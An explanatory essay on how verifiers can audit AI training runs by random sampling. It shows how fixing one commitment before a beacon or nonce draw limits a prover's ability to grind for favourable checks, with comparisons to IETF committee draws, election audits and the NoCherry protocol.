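A prover can't search for favourable checks if it has to hand over one commitment before the random value that selects the checks exists. It can still compute a million candidate roots in private, but it can't tell which of them are favourable. The attempt budget $Q$ falls to 1, and a cheating prover escapes with probability $q$, which is 0.65% for 1,000 false steps among 100,000 and 500 checks. Holding the prover to one draw is the hard part, because an agreement that tolerates second registrations, retries or missing answers restores some of its freedom to search.

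### The order of events

A sound inspection of a training run goes like this:

1. Both sides agree on the form of the claim, the number of checks, any pools, the procedure that turns a random value into step numbers, the source of that value, and what happens if the source fails.
2. The prover registers its claim and one root $R$ with someone it doesn't control, who notes the time and signs a receipt.
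3. Only then does a fresh random value $\rho$ appear.
4. Everyone computes $e=H(\text{claim}\,\Vert\,R\,\Vert\,\rho)$ and expands it into 500 step numbers.
5. The prover opens those records before a deadline.

Booth (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, a poster from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that public auditing needs a precisely specified deterministic process as well as randomness. If the agreement leaves open whether to skip a repeated step number or replace it with the next one, each random value yields two possible samples. If they were independent and the prover could choose between them, its chance of escape would double to 1.3%.

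Lim and Yong, who ran the grinding attack on GPT-2, have an authenticated service register the prover's commitment. The auditor issues a session identifier tied to the model, the request, the answer and the sampling policy, and the service accepts exactly one commitment for that identifier before any challenge is available. Their software can accept an external challenge, but whoever deploys it has to build the service.

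### A nonce or a beacon round

The fresh value can be a nonce, here a random number that the verifier draws for a single inspection. It can also come from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable values at announced times, in which case the agreement specifies in advance which round to use.

| | Nonce from the verifier | Beacon round named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier must trust | Only itself | Enough of the beacon's operators |
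| Whom a third party must trust | The verifier | The beacon's operators and whoever registered the commitment |
| Who can recheck the selection | Anyone who has the nonce, though its freshness rests on the verifier's word | Anyone, from the published value |
| Evidence of the order of events | Signed messages, if someone keeps them | The public date of the value and the receipt for the commitment |

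A nonce suits a verifier that only wants to convince itself, because it knows that it received the root $R$ before it sent the nonce. But the verifier can grind too. It sees $R$ before choosing the nonce, so it can try nonces until the sample includes a record it wants for intelligence purposes. Any given record appears in one sample out of 200, so this takes about 200 tries. Getting three particular records would take about 8 million. The verifier can rule this out by publishing a hash of its nonce before the prover registers.

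With a public randomness beacon, neither the prover nor the verifier chooses the challenge. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a quality audit. A producer that can predict the sample can falsify everything outside it, and an auditor that secretly controls the sample can make the goods look better or worse than they are. The proposed beacon issues 512 fresh random bits at regular intervals. It signs and time-stamps each value and links it to earlier ones by hashes, so that it can't change past values later. Checking the link between two values issued 50 years apart takes fewer than 200 values, which would matter to a government reviewing an old treaty inspection.

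Lim and Yong note that the date of a beacon value doesn't show when the prover's commitment became binding. That depends on the receipt. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, point out that a registrar colluding with the prover could accept a commitment after the draw and certify an earlier time, and that nobody could detect this from that receipt alone. They suggest establishing both an earliest and a latest time for the commitment. If it contains a recent beacon value, the prover must have signed it after that value appeared. An independent timestamp can show that it existed before the draw.

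Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, raise a different objection to beacons: users can't verify that a value is fresh if all the operators are corrupt. They take randomness from a quantum computer instead. The latest block of a blockchain determines a set of random circuits. The quantum computer's operator runs them and posts the results within a time limit too short for an ordinary computer to simulate the circuits. A statistical test then shows whether the results contain real randomness. Anyone can repeat the test later, but it takes a lot of computation.

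### What each extra draw is worth

Suppose the prover may try again $m$ times and gets an independent sample each time. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, its chance of escape rises from $q$ to

$$1-(1-q)^{m+1}$$

With 500 checks of 100,000 steps, this gives:

| Retries allowed | Escape with 1,000 false steps | Escape with 100 false steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 84.5% |
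| 3 | 2.6% | 97.6% |
| 9 | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| 99 | 47.9% | Practically 100% |

A verifier can offset a small, known number of retries by checking more steps. If 1% of steps are false, each doubling of the number of draws requires 69 more checks, so three retries (four draws in total) require 138. Uncounted draws are the main danger, and a prover can get them in several ways.

The simplest way for a prover to keep searching is to register many commitments and present only one. A state could register 100 roots that differ only in a salt, wait for the beacon, and show the verifier whichever root has a clean sample. It would escape detection 47.9% of the time. In an example by Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and an auditor samples 100. Five hidden registrations raise the chance of escape from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, each run must have one agreed name, each name must have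 one commitment, and the registrar must show the verifier everything it holds. The name has to belong to an accountable party, because anyone can create as many signing keys as they like. Yeoh and colleagues address the same problem in parallel runs of their protocol by having the verifier accept the first valid transcript after a time the verifier has set.

The prover may also be able to choose the beacon round. The drand network's quicknet beacon issues a value every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. If the prover registers one root but can later decide which round of the following hour counts, it has a 99.96% chance of finding a clean sample. Using a round from before the registration is worse, because the prover then knows $\rho$ while it can still change the root. In that case $\rho$ is just another constant in the hash, and the prover can grind as freely as it could without a beacon.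 The agreement therefore has to fix the round, or a formula for it, and the registrar has to reject every commitment that arrives after that round's value is published.

A prover that gets an unfavorable sample may report a disk fault and ask for a new session. If the new session identifier produces a new challenge, this is a retry like those in the table. Lim and Yong would tie every retry to the original request, so the prover could get more time to deliver its records, but with the same root, challenge and list of steps.

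Finally, the prover can refuse to answer. If the verifier treats a refusal as an inspection that didn't take place, a state with 1,000 false steps would need 154 sessions on average to get through, which any verifier would notice. A state with ten false steps would have to refuse only 4.9% of the time, which could pass for ordinary equipment failure.

Refusing a single record is subtler. Suppose the verifier forgives one unreadable record in 500. With 1% false steps, the state now escapes if the sample contains at most one of them:

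$$0.99^{500}+500\cdot0.01\cdot0.99^{499}\approx4.0\%$$

This is six times the original chance. A state with one false step, such as a pasted jump, would never be caught, because it would declare that record unreadable whenever the sample included it. Karamuk and colleagues therefore count as failed every selected item the prover doesn't open, and note that financial audit standards do the same when an auditor can't examine a selected item.

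Fines don't replace these rules. By the same paper's calculation, if an audit catches a single bad item 10% of the time, a fine of nine times the gain is enough to deter a prover that only weighs expected profit. If the prover has five hidden attempts, the fine has to be 99,999 times the gain.

### Committees, ballots and cargo

Other fields have long used this order of events. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, fills its nominations committee by lot every year. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004) describes how to pick ten people from about 100 volunteers in a way anyone can verify. The organisers publish a numbered list of names, the exact algorithm, and the future events that will supply the randomness, such as particular lottery draws. Afterwards, the community has about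 a week to repeat the calculation.

Much of the document is about removing small choices that could affect the selection. Nobody may add or remove a name after the list is published, since that would change every later selection. A person whose eligibility is in doubt stays on the list, and the organisers skip the name if it comes up. Eastlake advises against using share prices and trading volumes, because if a figure is published in thousands one year and hundreds the next, someone has to decide how to round it. He also wants the last source to supply much of the randomness. If the earlier results are already known and the last one is a race with ten possible winners, anyone who can fix the race can choose among up to ten draws.

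In 2006 the committee's chair, Andrew Lange, ran into two of these problems at once. According to his notice, forwarded in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (Farber, 2006), the list had come out late and included a sitting member of a board whose members were not eligible. The draw hadn't selected that person, but Lange cancelled the result and repeated the draw with new stock-market figures. A critic in the IETF's *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006) replied that the process depends "entirely on there being no degree of freedom" for the official in charge, and asked for a written procedure for exceptions. A defender of the redraw argued on the Interesting People mailing list that nobody had had time to challenge the list before the random figures came out, so only new figures could repair the process.

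Both had a point. Nothing in the notice suggests that Lange wanted a different result, but an official who did could have used the same power. A volunteer in a pool of 100 has a 10% chance of getting one of the ten seats. If a friendly chair may order one redraw when the volunteer misses out, the chance rises to 19%.

When a selected member couldn't serve in 2015, the chair avoided a second draw by announcing that he would run the same algorithm on the same random inputs and take the eleventh name (Alvestrand, 2015, *Nomcom 2015*). This leaves a smaller gap, because the order of the remaining names is public by then and a member who declines hands the seat to a known person, as Eastlake (2024) explains in a draft revision of *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*. As an optional remedy, he suggests that the administrator fix a secret seed before the draw and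 use it to reshuffle the remaining names. In an inspection of a training run, replacing an unreadable record with the next one on the list would be a mistake even with a reshuffle, because the prover would get rid of the record it least wants to show.

Lotteries also have few possible outcomes. A four-digit daily game has 10,000, and a state can compute the sample for each of them before it registers a root. If 1,000 steps are false, the sample for an average root misses all of them in 65 of the 10,000 outcomes. A state that tried a billion roots would find one that works for about 119 outcomes, raising its chance of escape from 0.65% to about 1.2%. A 256-bit beacon value has far too many possibilities for a state to compute the sample for each one.

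Election auditors can generate randomness by rolling dice, which observers understand and can watch. Officials finalize the list of all ballots before the draw. Thirty-nine rolls of a ten-sided die give more than 128 bits of randomness, enough to rule out the search that worked against the lottery. The computer scientist Ron Rivest helped prompt the NIST beacon project by suggesting that public randomness could help audit voting machines. He later named the beacon as an alternative to dice.

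Karamuk and colleagues report that, in an audit scheme described by NIST, the organiser publishes a statement $S$ that fixes what it will sample and how. The seed is then $H(S\,\Vert\,B)$, where $B$ is a later beacon value. The challenge $e$ above is constructed the same way. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the aim is to prevent auditors from biasing the selection, protect them from accusations of bias, and keep the audited party from knowing the selection in advance. NIST also mentions cargo inspections, where a trusted beacon could let traders distinguish containers that officials opened at random from those they opened "for other reasons". A state that suspects its inspectors of spying would also value being able to make this distinction.

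### Sampling private data with several registrars

Karamuk and colleagues at Forest AI have built these rules into a protocol called NoCherry. They designed it for owners of private AI benchmarks who want to show that their test questions are sound without publishing them all. The owner hashes each item with a salt, signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers. The list includes the number $a$ of the current drand round, and the value of round $a+2$ determines the sample. Every server rejects a list that arrives less than a second before that round. Each server that accepts the list signs a receipt, and anyone with the receipts and the opened items can check the whole procedure offline.

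Including the round number in the list prevents an accidental second draw. In tests without it, each server used the next round after a list arrived. Three servers with artificial delays between them assigned the same list to different rounds in 211 of 420 trials. The samples differed in 208 of those, so an owner could have chosen between them. When the list fixed the round, all 807 accepted submissions used the intended round.

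Only one of the required servers has to be honest, because it will sign just one list for each name and the verifier accepts no audit without a receipt from every server. But the owner learns its sample as soon as the beacon value appears, and could then hide the receipts, claim that a server never answered, and start again under a new name. This claim would be plausible, because even with the better of two ways to pick the current round, 14 of 140 trials didn't complete at one or more of the three servers, all of them with delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds. The verifier therefore asks every server which list it holds under the agreed name. If any server holds one, the audit must use that list, and the owner fails without a complete set of receipts. An honest owner can fail this way too, so the designers suggest drawing from a later round when submissions need more time. Waiting an hour would do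 no harm for a training run that lasts weeks.

The computation is negligible. Committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and checking a receipt took 0.12 to 0.24 seconds. The list takes 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for a run of 100,000 steps. But the experiments used three servers on a local test system, and nobody has yet used this version in production. The sample also covers only what the owner put on the list.

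### What would suit rival states

Requiring several registrars, of which only one must be honest, suits rival states well, though none of these designs was made for them. Every state that wants to rely on the result can run its own server and trust that one. The servers see only hashes, so the prover reveals no training data by registering. But a hostile server could block an inspection by refusing to register anything. The agreement would need a substitute for that case, such as printing the 32-byte root in an official gazette.

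The states can treat the random value similarly, using the design by Kelsey and colleagues to combine several beacons run by different countries. The result is good if even one beacon is run honestly. Each beacon commits to its next random number one round ahead, before its operator can see the others' numbers. The prover, its rival and a neutral country could each contribute a beacon, though the last to publish could still withhold its value if it disliked the outcome.

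With an inspector at the data centre, the host hands over the root on paper, both sign it, and the inspector then rolls dice in front of the host to choose the challenge. This needs no outside connection, and neither side has to trust the other's computer. Third countries would have to trust that the two hadn't arranged the result, so the inspector might add a later beacon value to the hash.

The prover should also deposit commitments regularly during the run. If it commits only at the end, it can spend months inventing a better history. With daily deposits, a state that turns to forbidden data on day 60 can't revise its record of the first 59 days. Among the designs for training, the one by Xia and colleagues comes closest to this, because the provider commits to every step as it happens. They tested it using a real drand value, a tiny model and 20 recorded steps. The value selected steps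 6, 7 and 13, and the auditor caught an invented update at step 7. A draw of three steps had a 15% chance of including step 7, so the test shows that the parts work together but doesn't measure how often they catch a cheat.

When challenges come from outside the prover, the verifier can draw checks after every deposit, and the prover can then delete the records it no longer needs. Checking after every deposit is dangerous when the prover's own hashes choose the checks, because the prover can redo one part at a time. Suppose 1% of the steps are false, spread evenly over 20 deposits, and the verifier draws 100 checks after each. The prover passes all 20 rounds with probability $0.99^{2000}$, or about $1.9\times10^{-9}$, the same as with a single draw of 2,000 checks. If the prover may retry once per deposit, the probability rises to $3.4\times10^{-5}$, about 18,000 times as much. One retry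 for the whole run raises it only to $2.5\times10^{-8}$, so any retry allowance should apply to the whole run, not to each deposit.

Third countries could later recheck the receipts, beacon values, list of selected steps and Merkle paths. They couldn't repeat the training steps without the data, so for those they would depend on a signed result from the verifier or from a neutral computing cluster like the one Shavit proposes.

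### An outside challenge or more checks?

A prover and verifier with no live channel can still use an outside challenge. They need only a place to register the transcript and a public random value that both can read. This works even for a training run that finished years ago, since the prover can register the old transcript today and use next week's beacon value. If there is no registrar or no randomness source that the proof's eventual readers would trust, the verifier's only option is to accept a sample selected by the prover and demand more checks.

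Extra checks are a workable substitute for an outside challenge when violations are 1% or more, though they require repeating more training and opening more records. They aren't workable for small violations. To have a 90% chance of catching ten false steps among 100,000, a verifier with an outside challenge has to check about 20,600 steps. Without one, against a prover that can try $2^{64}$ commitments, it would have to check about 99,000, nearly the whole run.

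One advantage of more checks is that they still work if someone has corrupted the source of randomness. A prover that learns $\rho$ early is back to ordinary grinding, because the hash still covers the claim and the root. The 2,759 checks that limit a single draw to a one-in-a-trillion chance of escape would then delay one machine making a million attempts a second for about 13 days, and a state with thousands of machines for minutes. With 7,173 checks, the verifier would keep the same margin against $2^{64}$ attempts even if the beacon gave no protection. A verifier that can't run that many gains little from a smaller increase, since 300 more checks make the search only about 20 times longer. Adding another country's beacon to the hash would protect the verifier better and take almost no computation.
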